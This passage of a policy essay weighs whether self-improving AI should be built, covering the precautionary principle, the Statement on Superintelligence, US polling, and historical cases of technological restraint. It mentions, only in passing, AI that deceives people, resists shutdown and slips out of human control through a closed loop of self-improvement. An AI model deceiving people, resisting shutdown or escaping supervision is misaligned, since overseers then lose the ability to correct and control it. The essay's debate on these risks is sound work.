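Contractualists compare the claims of individuals, and people who are never born have none. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought we had a duty to humanity itself. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that modern technology had raised moral questions without precedent in traditional ethics. He concluded that no one may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in an essay in the *Claremont Review of Books*). "Essence" matters here because people might survive an AI takeover but lose any say in how they live.

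Jonas would reject a 1 percent risk of extinction even if it brought enormous wealth. He allowed that leaders might risk a great deal to escape a terrible evil, but not to improve tolerable lives. Bostrom could reply that death from old age is a terrible evil. But humanity has always survived it, so it is not the kind of threat Jonas had in mind.

Taken literally, "never" brings back the problem with driving, because almost any powerful new technology has some tiny chance of ending humanity. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider, they considered whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. They went ahead partly because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without doing so. It would have been silly to abandon the collider just because nobody could prove the risk was zero. But we have no similar natural record for self-improving AI.

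Jonas's rule can also forbid both building a self-improving AI and waiting, which leaves no guidance. If the AI would have stopped an engineered plague, delaying it also gambles with humanity's existence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the *precautionary principle*, which forbid an activity until someone has shown it to be safe.

Under a weaker principle that avoids this problem, people should act on good evidence of serious danger without waiting for proof, and should ask for stronger evidence of safety when more is at stake. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but he would refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. The two responses are consistent because in the second case being wrong would kill him.

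Waiting also leaves more options open. A government that waits can still allow the system next year, but it can't go back to waiting once it has lost control of the system. This is a reason to wait when the two dangers are of similar size, but not to wait however long it takes, since the people who die in the meantime can't be brought back either.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a short public appeal. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until two conditions hold:

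- There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
- There is "strong public buy-in".

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, reported early on that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. More than 71,000 have now signed, 5,000 of them through the campaign group Ekō. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, and the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice among the other signatories. Few causes unite these people, so the Statement is hard to dismiss as the work of one political camp. But most of them have no special knowledge of AI, and their signatures are not evidence about the size of the risk.

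Under the second condition, even a safe superintelligence would need the public's approval. This is sensibly a much weaker requirement than unanimous consent. Hansson notes that if each of us could veto any risk, you could stop me driving and I could stop you heating your house with coal, and we would end up with "a society of stalemates". But a majority can gamble unfairly with a minority's lives, so public approval doesn't guarantee fairness.

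Both conditions are also vague. It is unclear which scientists must agree, or whether "public" means one country's voters or the world's. The ban would also apply to superintelligence rather than to RSI, the process most likely to lead to it. A company could let its systems design their successors and maintain that it was not yet building superintelligence.

### What people tell pollsters

The same month, the institute published Bryson Gillette's poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Several organisations have since asked Americans similar questions, among them the AI Policy Institute in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders report on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports on one by Data for Progress about a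 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults, online | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in web panels | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |
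| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards? | 21% ban; 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, 2026 (Common Dreams) | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Ortutay and Sanders) | 2,140 adults, probability-based panel | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
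| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Which of four options for AI companies is closest to your view? | 47% slow down; 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Among the same voters, support for a ban fell from 63 percent to 21 percent when they could choose mandatory standards instead. Quoting only one of those figures is misleading. Still, none of these polls shows strong public support for building superintelligence now. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them.

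Bryson Gillette came closest to asking about recursive self-improvement. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned systems designing better AI systems, and were told that there were both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Then 64 percent said that systems improving beyond human intervention was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Among those who scored best on a test of what AI can already do, 75 percent said so, compared with 52 percent among those who scored worst. This gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people more cautious, because the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who had heard about the dangers were bound to do better. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development.

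In the same poll, 67 percent expected superhuman AI to be developed. Many people evidently expect something that they think shouldn't happen.

All of these polls are American, and about 96 percent of the people at risk live elsewhere.

### Who should decide?

Americans disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of voters, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. Bryson Gillette's respondents ranked international scientific organisations and national regulators near the top, and AI companies fourth.

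One objection is that publics and governments choose badly too. Voters know little about the subject, and their answers change with the options they are given. Governments have their own reasons to hurry. President Trump, for example, has opposed slowing down because he fears China will gain an advantage. Governments have also taken enormous risks without consulting the public. Hansson mentions that the Pentagon secretly assigned numbers to how bad it would be to launch a nuclear strike by accident and how bad it would be to fail to answer a real attack, and used those numbers in designing its command systems.

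These are good reasons to doubt that a government would decide well, but they don't give a company the right to decide instead. A surgeon may not operate without a patient's permission, even if the patient is making a foolish choice. Voters who survive a government's bad gamble can also replace that government, but they can't vote out a company's chief executive.

Company leaders also have a lot of money at stake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies slow down under outside supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects him to revise them if they hinder the company. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can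 impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers pay them as much as its staff earn, he thinks they will be no more independent than Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

A proposal can help Anthropic and still be a good idea, and Amodei wants governments to make some of these checks compulsory. But Karpf's main point doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If a company can withdraw its evaluators' access or redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's report, it still decides how much risk everyone else takes.

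A better arrangement would require several parties to approve the system. Scientists with no stake in the company could judge whether it was safe, and an elected government could judge whether people wanted it. But each extra veto makes it more likely that a good system will be blocked, and sick people will suffer much of the resulting harm.

Even then, the American government could speak only for Americans. If it let a company go ahead, it would put at risk billions of foreigners who had no vote. Refusing might deprive some of them of a cure, but they could still try to develop one themselves.

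## Is self-improving AI inevitable?

If one country refuses to build self-improving AI, others can still try. Many people conclude that refusing is pointless because somebody is bound to succeed. They are making the *inevitability claim*, which is that people will build a technology whatever anyone decides about whether they should. But people use "inevitable" for several different predictions, and they often give evidence for a weak one and then rely on a much stronger one.

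### Four predictions

Someone who calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) inevitable may be predicting that people will build it:

- *eventually*, at some point in the future;
- *by a given date*, such as 2030;
- *in a given form*, such as a closed loop with no people in it, as opposed to a slower process that people supervise;
- *whatever anyone does*, so that no law, treaty or change of mind would prevent it.

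A forecast that people will build something by a certain date includes a guess about what they will choose, so evidence for it doesn't show that they couldn't choose otherwise. An estate agent who predicts that a house will sell by June assumes that the owner won't take it off the market, though he still could. In May 2026 Clark told Axios that an AI would probably train its own successor by the end of 2028. This is consistent with what he and Favaro wrote for Anthropic the next month, that RSI "is not inevitable".

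Arguments that self-improving AI is inevitable often confuse "eventually" with "now". In *On Inevitability* (2026), Borretti points out that almost anything will happen if we wait long enough. Even human extinction is inevitable in that sense, because of thermodynamics, but that is no reason to bring it about now. Borretti suggests attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable", so that someone who thinks superintelligence will arrive within a decade has to call it "10-inevitable" and defend that claim.

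Even "whatever anyone does" is ambiguous. It could mean only that somebody will eventually build RSI under every policy the world might follow, which could be true even if it happened in 2029 under one policy and 2150 under another. To show that the choice of policy makes no difference, someone would have to show that RSI would first be built at about the same time under all of them.

Few people argue that self-improving AI can't even be delayed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend inevitability about as strongly as anyone, and even they say that attempts to block a technology "will only delay the inevitable". But people who want to slow AI down are mostly asking for delay, and a few more years for safety research could be worth having even if no policy could gain more.

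### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that unless science and technology more or less stop developing, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that even neglected research gets easier as instruments and general understanding improve, so a project that once needed an enormous effort comes to need only a tiny one. The first human genome took more than a decade and billions of dollars to sequence, but a laboratory can now sequence one for a few hundred dollars.

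Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop no matter how long people tried, or people might keep doing science and still never develop some technology they could have developed.

People tend to infer much more from the conjecture than it supports. It gives no dates, and Bostrom says it is compatible with an alternative history in which the Industrial Revolution never happens. It also concerns capabilities, which people can often gain in more than one way, so they could learn to cure a disease without using RSI. Bostrom adds that people who gain a capability need not use it.

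The argument that no ban on RSI can last forever depends on the annual risk of failure staying the same. If a worldwide ban has a 1 percent chance of failing every year, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk starts at 1 percent but halves every decade, the chance that the ban ever fails is only about 18 percent.

Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the annual risk of someone building the system would rise, since building it would keep getting easier. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason it might fall. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. It is plausible that the system would eventually be built, but that is a guess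 about institutions centuries from now, and it is of little use to a government deciding what to do this year.

### When several people invent the same thing

A second argument for inevitability is that people have often made the same invention independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil add that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

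INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same invention. The list also doesn't show how many inventions occurred to only one person. Clancy finds in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less so for the rest. The companies already know RSI would be big, so this finding gives no reason to expect that it will be overlooked.

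The more serious problem is that simultaneous invention shows only that no particular inventor was necessary. Without Bell, the world would have had Gray's telephone. But Bell and Gray were responding to the same patent system and the same potential customers, and nobody was trying to stop either of them. Evidence that an invention would survive the loss of one inventor doesn't show that it would survive a law that applied to all of them.

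Ogburn and Thomas's conclusion also depends on the preconditions being in place. One precondition of frontier AI is an enormous number of advanced chips, which governments can restrict. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil themselves estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. They use this to argue that invention follows quickly once it is possible. The estimate fits that view, but it also suggests that without the chips the invention would have had to wait.

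They also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, professional armies and tax officials, much as Spain did, despite more than 10,000 years without contact. The entrepreneur Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Incas domesticated llamas but loaded goods onto their backs instead of hitching them to carts. *No True Scotland*, by Matthijs Maas, mentions Cahokia, a powerful hierarchical society in North America that had no writing.

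These cases refute the view that every society makes the same inventions in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the view that every technology arrives eventually, since Mexico now has wheels. Drago anticipates this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, because any missing technology could still turn up later. That is fair, but a claim that is hard to test can still be true.

Clancy's *Are technologies inevitable* reaches a more moderate conclusion. If human history ran again, the timing, order and details of technology might be very different, but the major paradigms would probably appear eventually in some form. If Clancy is right, policy can affect when RSI arrives and what form it takes, even if something like it comes in the end.

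### Competition as a filter

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. Scholars now mostly use "determinist" as an insult, partly because it is unclear what would force a society to adopt a technology it doesn't want.

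In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an answer, which he called *military–economic adaptationism*. It works roughly like natural selection. Societies that adopt powerful technologies become richer and better armed, and the others must then copy them, fall behind or be conquered. Eventually, nearly all the surviving societies have the technologies, whether or not anyone wanted that result. A king may reject guns out of respect for his swordsmen, but if his neighbour accepts them, his successors may have to accept them too.

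In Dafoe's account, culture and politics may decide which technologies people use in a single country over ten years, but competition removes the choices that make societies weak over centuries and across the whole world. So someone can accept this account and still think that a decision about AI in 2027 is entirely open.

The mechanism also works only if a technology makes its adopters stronger. Competition would not favour a society that lost control of its own AI. But selection works only after the fact, so it wouldn't stop the first society from making that mistake, and if the mistake killed everyone, no other society would be left to learn from it. Over the next few years, the outcome depends on whether leaders *expect* to lose by waiting, which depends on what they believe about AI and about each other. These beliefs can change much faster than societies rise and fall.

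In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, Keller accepts a good deal of determinism. Keller thinks, for example, that growing rice leads to different societies from growing wheat, because irrigation requires people to coordinate. But Keller objects to the picture of humanity as a stream running down to the valley floor. Plenty of water is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Likewise, the Amish have kept their way of life despite strong incentives to give it up.

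The Amish are a weak counterexample to Dafoe's argument because they live in a country with a powerful modern army and don't have to defend themselves. They show that a group can ignore competition while someone stronger protects it, but no one can protect the whole world that way.

Keller's better example is the end of the British Empire. Keller thinks the American colonies, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent, since Britain was too small to rule them forever. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. An Indian politician who called independence inevitable in 1946 would have been right, but would still have had good reason to care how it happened. How RSI happens matters too, since the difference between a supervised process and a closed loop may determine whether people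 keep control.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Their essay is about AI that replaces workers, but AI research is a kind of work, so full automation would include RSI. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and people tend to invent it soon after it becomes possible.
2. People can hold back a technology if it has good substitutes, as nuclear power does, or if its advantages come slowly, as those of human cloning would.
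3. They can't hold back a technology that quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides.
4. AI that does a whole job without people will have such an advantage over AI that merely helps people do it.
5. So people will build AI that does every job, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or to wait for others.

Cleaning illustrates step 4. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a good reason to expect pressure towards a closed loop in AI research, because a company whose researchers must approve every experiment can go only as fast as they can approve them. Anthropic has already found this with code review.

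But the comparison assumes that the robots clean the rooms. If each robot built the next one and nobody could tell what the later ones would do, a customer might reasonably prefer the vacuum cleaner. Borretti argues that humans would lose control of superintelligence and so would get none of its economic benefits. If company leaders believed that, they would have no economic reason to build it. So the "unavoidable economic incentives" in the essay depend partly on how dangerous people think the technology is, which evidence could change.

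Step 3 is harder to assess. Drago complains that it can't be tested, because whenever people do hold back a technology, a defender can say that its advantage wasn't decisive. This objection would be good if we could recognize a decisive advantage only by people's failure to resist it, but we can often estimate an advantage beforehand. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil say that human cloning would take decades or centuries to make a country more competitive, which is plausible whether or not anyone ever clones a human. A technology that promised a large, quick advantage but that people gave up anyway would therefore count against step 3.

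Drago is more convincing about step 2. Nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price until governments had subsidised wind and solar power for decades. So people can sometimes create a substitute for a technology they want to avoid. For RSI, the obvious candidate is AI research that people supervise. It would be slower than a closed loop, so governments might have to forbid the loop as well as support supervised research.

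He also argues that the rise of AI resulted from choices. Google published the design behind modern language models when it would have been more profitable to keep it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, citing the fact that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. But the forecasts may have shortened only because the earlier ones were wrong.

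The essay ends with an advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago replies that nobody needs to recruit for something that is bound to happen. He compares Mechanize to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. The advertisement doesn't strictly contradict the essay, because people can try to hasten an event that would otherwise happen later. But if engineers can bring the event forward by joining, other people can presumably delay it.

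### Who gains from the claim

The advertisement does show that Mechanize has a use for the belief that its product is inevitable. In December 2025, O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, made this charge against the whole industry in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. When executives say nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can’t stop us". He argues that talk of inevitable superintelligence helps AI companies raise money, avoid regulation and present themselves as humanity's guardians.

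A claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it. But the profit is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, and to be suspicious when a company gives "someone else would do it" as its excuse. O'Sullivan's other main argument is less convincing than it used to be. He noted that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and that the date keeps moving back. That was a reasonable argument for most of that period, but AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors.

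His theory also doesn't easily explain why Favaro and Clark, who work for a company that would profit from RSI, deny that it is inevitable. They argue that progress may stall, for instance because factories can't make chips fast enough or because making models larger doesn't give them good research judgment, and that people may also choose to slow down. Favaro and Clark say Anthropic would expect to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

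Favaro and Clark's second reason is that people could prevent RSI if they built an adequate system of checks, which does not exist yet. Several companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to check on the others. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. How hard it would be to build such a system depends largely on how many developers there are to check.

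### How many people could build it?

Very few companies are at the frontier of AI, and Borretti questions whether something so centralized can be inevitable. Borretti counts only two, both in the same city, though many people would add Google. Each small advance costs the two companies hundreds of billions of dollars, Borretti says, and they draw on such a small pool of specialists that the same people move back and forth between them. By contrast, many countries once considered building nuclear weapons, and even North Korea managed it.

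The supply of chips is even more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells commercially. Three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory used with these chips. A few governments could therefore make it very difficult for anyone to assemble a new frontier data centre, though they couldn't easily do anything about the chips companies already have.

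Because the work is concentrated, a small number of decisions could stop it, but that doesn't mean anyone will make them. Borretti thinks AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, which is hard to believe when they can spend hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Sullivan thinks nearly the opposite, that governments hold back from regulating because they fear handicapping their national champions.

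The best argument against relying on concentration is that others soon catch up. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much. But with either lag, a frontier company that stopped by itself would not stay ahead for long.

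A follower can catch up partly because it gets cheaper to match any given level of ability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the amount of computation needed to do so had been halving about every eight months. (Besiroglu and Erdil went on to found Mechanize with Barnett.) Suppose that the price of computation also halves every two years. The total cost then halves every six months, since

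1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6.

A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1 million in five years. This estimate is uncertain, but even at the slow end of its range, with the computation required halving only every 14 months, the cost would fall to about $9 million. Hundreds of universities and thousands of companies could afford that. If the first system capable of full RSI cost $1 billion, a government could prevent others from building one by watching a handful of companies, but only for a few years.

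This is the best evidence that prevention will become harder, but it is limited in two ways. First, the falling costs are for things people already know how to make, and nobody has yet built an AI that can design its successors without human help. If the leaders stopped before reaching that point, followers would catch up within months and then have to pay for the next advance themselves, with fewer chips. Second, costs fall partly because of the leaders' own research, and followers often learn from the leaders' models, so costs would probably fall more slowly if the leaders stopped.

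Second, RSI needs computing power for experiments as well as a trained model. On Cotra's assumptions, a small group that got hold of a capable model would still improve it much more slowly than a company with a hundred times as many chips. The group might be able to do terrible damage with the model it had, but that danger is separate from RSI.

As of the end of 2026, self-improving AI is not inevitable, because a few governments acting together could stop the companies closest to building it. It may become closer to inevitable as costs fall, unless governments also limit who can buy large numbers of chips.

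### How the belief can make itself true

Robert Merton, the sociologist whom Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil quote on simultaneous discovery, also coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his 1948 example, a false rumour spreads that a financially sound bank is about to fail. Depositors believe it and rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

O'Sullivan describes something similar in AI. Investors put in money because they think superintelligence is near, researchers join the companies they expect to build it, and governments delay regulation to avoid falling behind. Other kinds of AI research lose money and people, which leaves fewer alternatives later. This belief couldn't make RSI work if it were technically impossible, but it makes RSI arrive sooner if it is possible.

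Borretti adds that believing superintelligence is certain changes what people try to do. An executive who believes it decides his company had better build it first. An official decides her country must beat China. Someone worried about safety tries to make the system safe and hardly considers preventing it, even if it can't be made safe. Each of them may be reasoning well from the premise. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats this kind of determinism as a barrier to democratic control of technology in general.

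Opponents of RSI can help to bring it about in the same way. Suppose that 64 of 100 legislators want to restrict it, but each will vote for a restriction only if she expects it to pass, because a failed attempt would lose her donors and gain her nothing. The restriction gets 64 votes if they all expect it to pass, and none if they all expect it to fail. They want the same thing in both cases, so the lack of votes wouldn't show that they didn't want a restriction.

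Persuading people to be more hopeful is not a reliable remedy, because a depositor who trusts a bank while everyone else withdraws their money will lose her savings. Runs on American banks became much rarer after the government began insuring deposits in the 1930s, because depositors no longer had to guess what the others would do. A reliable way to check that rivals had stopped training could do the same for a company that would rather slow down but doesn't trust the others to join it.

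## Have people ever held back from a technology they could have built?

A few governments acting together could stop self-improving AI, but that matters little if governments never stop technologies this way. People show *restraint* when they could build a technology but choose not to, or choose to delay it.

Two essays argue that restraint is common. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet internet. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people make real choices about technology and that the economic pressure on them is weaker than most people think.

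Some cases on Maas's list don't show restraint. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. Maas says that American drivers gave up electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars also had a much longer range. We can learn about AI from a case only if people had a reason to want the technology, had some prospect of building it, and held back at least partly because they thought it was dangerous or wrong.

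### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, at Stanford, joined DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to the DNA of a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the combined DNA might get into bacteria, although Berg didn't plan to put it there. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

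Others kept going, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. Cohen and Boyer signed it, although they had as much to gain from continuing as anyone. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the ban on editing human embryos, quotes the letter's warning about new infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance".

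Everyone observed the moratorium, even though any well-equipped laboratory could have ignored the letter and perhaps made a famous discovery while its rivals waited. Many scientists did protest. At a meeting the year before the letter, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research, and said that "it behooves us to accept some risk", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. People now make the same argument against delaying AI.

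The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks, and researchers had to shower on the way out. Some others required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money.

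The fears turned out to be mistaken. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. The case shows that ambitious people will pause when they don't know how dangerous their work is. However, these scientists paused for months and then built the technology.

Thirty years later, Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same approach would work for newer disputes such as the one over embryonic stem cells. In 1974 the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves, and they reached a decision before anyone had organised a lasting opposition. Later disputes involved more money and deeper conflicts over values. AI researchers also raised the alarm themselves, but an enormous amount of money is now at stake.

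### Edited babies

*Germline editing* changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a cheap tool for cutting genes. Hundreds of laboratories could have tried it on embryos and started a pregnancy. Parents would have paid to spare their children an inherited disease, and whoever did it first would be famous. But many countries had laws against it, and scientists broadly agreed that it was too early. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the safety problems were solved and there was wide agreement in society.

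He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had forged the ethics approval. Several American scientists had known about his plans and hadn't made them public. The girls had little to gain from the edits. Their father carried HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing it on, and the edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV.

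Berg and other prominent scientists responded by calling for a worldwide moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. A Russian biologist who also wanted to edit embryos did not get his government's support. By the time the summit met again in London in 2023, nobody else had announced an edited baby. The agreement may not last, because in 2025 American start-ups raised money to work on embryo editing.

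Grace points out that countries have held back from editing humans without any explicit agreement, even though editing might make them more competitive. But this kind of restraint can survive a breach, because a breach harms a few children and the authorities can then punish whoever was responsible. If one company's closed loop led to a system nobody could control, it would be too late for punishment to help.

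### Biological weapons

Any country with a good pharmaceutical industry can make biological weapons, and several had done so by the 1960s. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. Germs are slow and unpredictable weapons, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to kill large numbers of people cheaply. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or stockpile such weapons but provides for no inspectors.

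The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, ran much of it and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. In 1992, twenty years after the signing, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

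The treaty did some good. As far as anyone knows, the United States has kept to it for more than fifty years, and most other countries have never had a programme. But Nixon gave up a weapon he thought the country could do without, while the Soviet leaders wanted theirs more and could hide it inside an industry that also made vaccines.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, so roughly three-quarters did not produce a lasting arsenal.

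Some of the states that gave up on nuclear weapons could certainly have built them. Sweden worked towards a bomb in the 1950s and abandoned the idea in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990. Such states gave up valuable protection against invasion. The United States made this easier for its allies by promising to defend them, and it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when it found them working on weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors visited civilian nuclear plants, so a government that held back could have some confidence that its neighbours were doing the same.

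Kennedy wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests, so he had a reason to emphasise the worst case. But he may also have been right about what would have happened without treaties and alliances. A forecast can turn out wrong because people fear what it predicts and act to prevent it.

Restraint over nuclear weapons had limits. The first nuclear states kept their weapons and built tens of thousands more. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and tested a bomb in 2006. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for assurances about its borders, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it's unclear whether keeping them would have prevented the war, but governments asked to give up a powerful technology will probably consider its example.

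Most of this effort went into stopping countries from copying a weapon that already existed. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to stop people inventing something than to stop it spreading, because once it exists, the designs are available and the benefits are clear. If so, full recursive self-improvement (RSI) should be easier to prevent now than to stop from spreading after someone has achieved it.

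### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life uses the same version of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite versions. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain why it could be so dangerous:

- The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't reproduce inside it, and most microbes that eat bacteria couldn't digest it.
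- Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they would probably respond weakly or not at all.
- Most sugars in nature would be the wrong way round for it, which would slow its growth. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, are the same in a mirror, and it could live on those.

A slow-growing bacterium can still spread if hardly anything kills it. Cooper and Sweere think mirror bacteria would be essentially impossible to remove once they got into an environment.

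Nobody can make a mirror cell yet, and estimates of how long it would take range from 10 to 30 years. Early supporters hoped for what *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes as a separate industrial biology, with organisms that natural diseases couldn't infect. That resistance to infection now frightens people. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 to two teams that aimed to design and build mirror cells.

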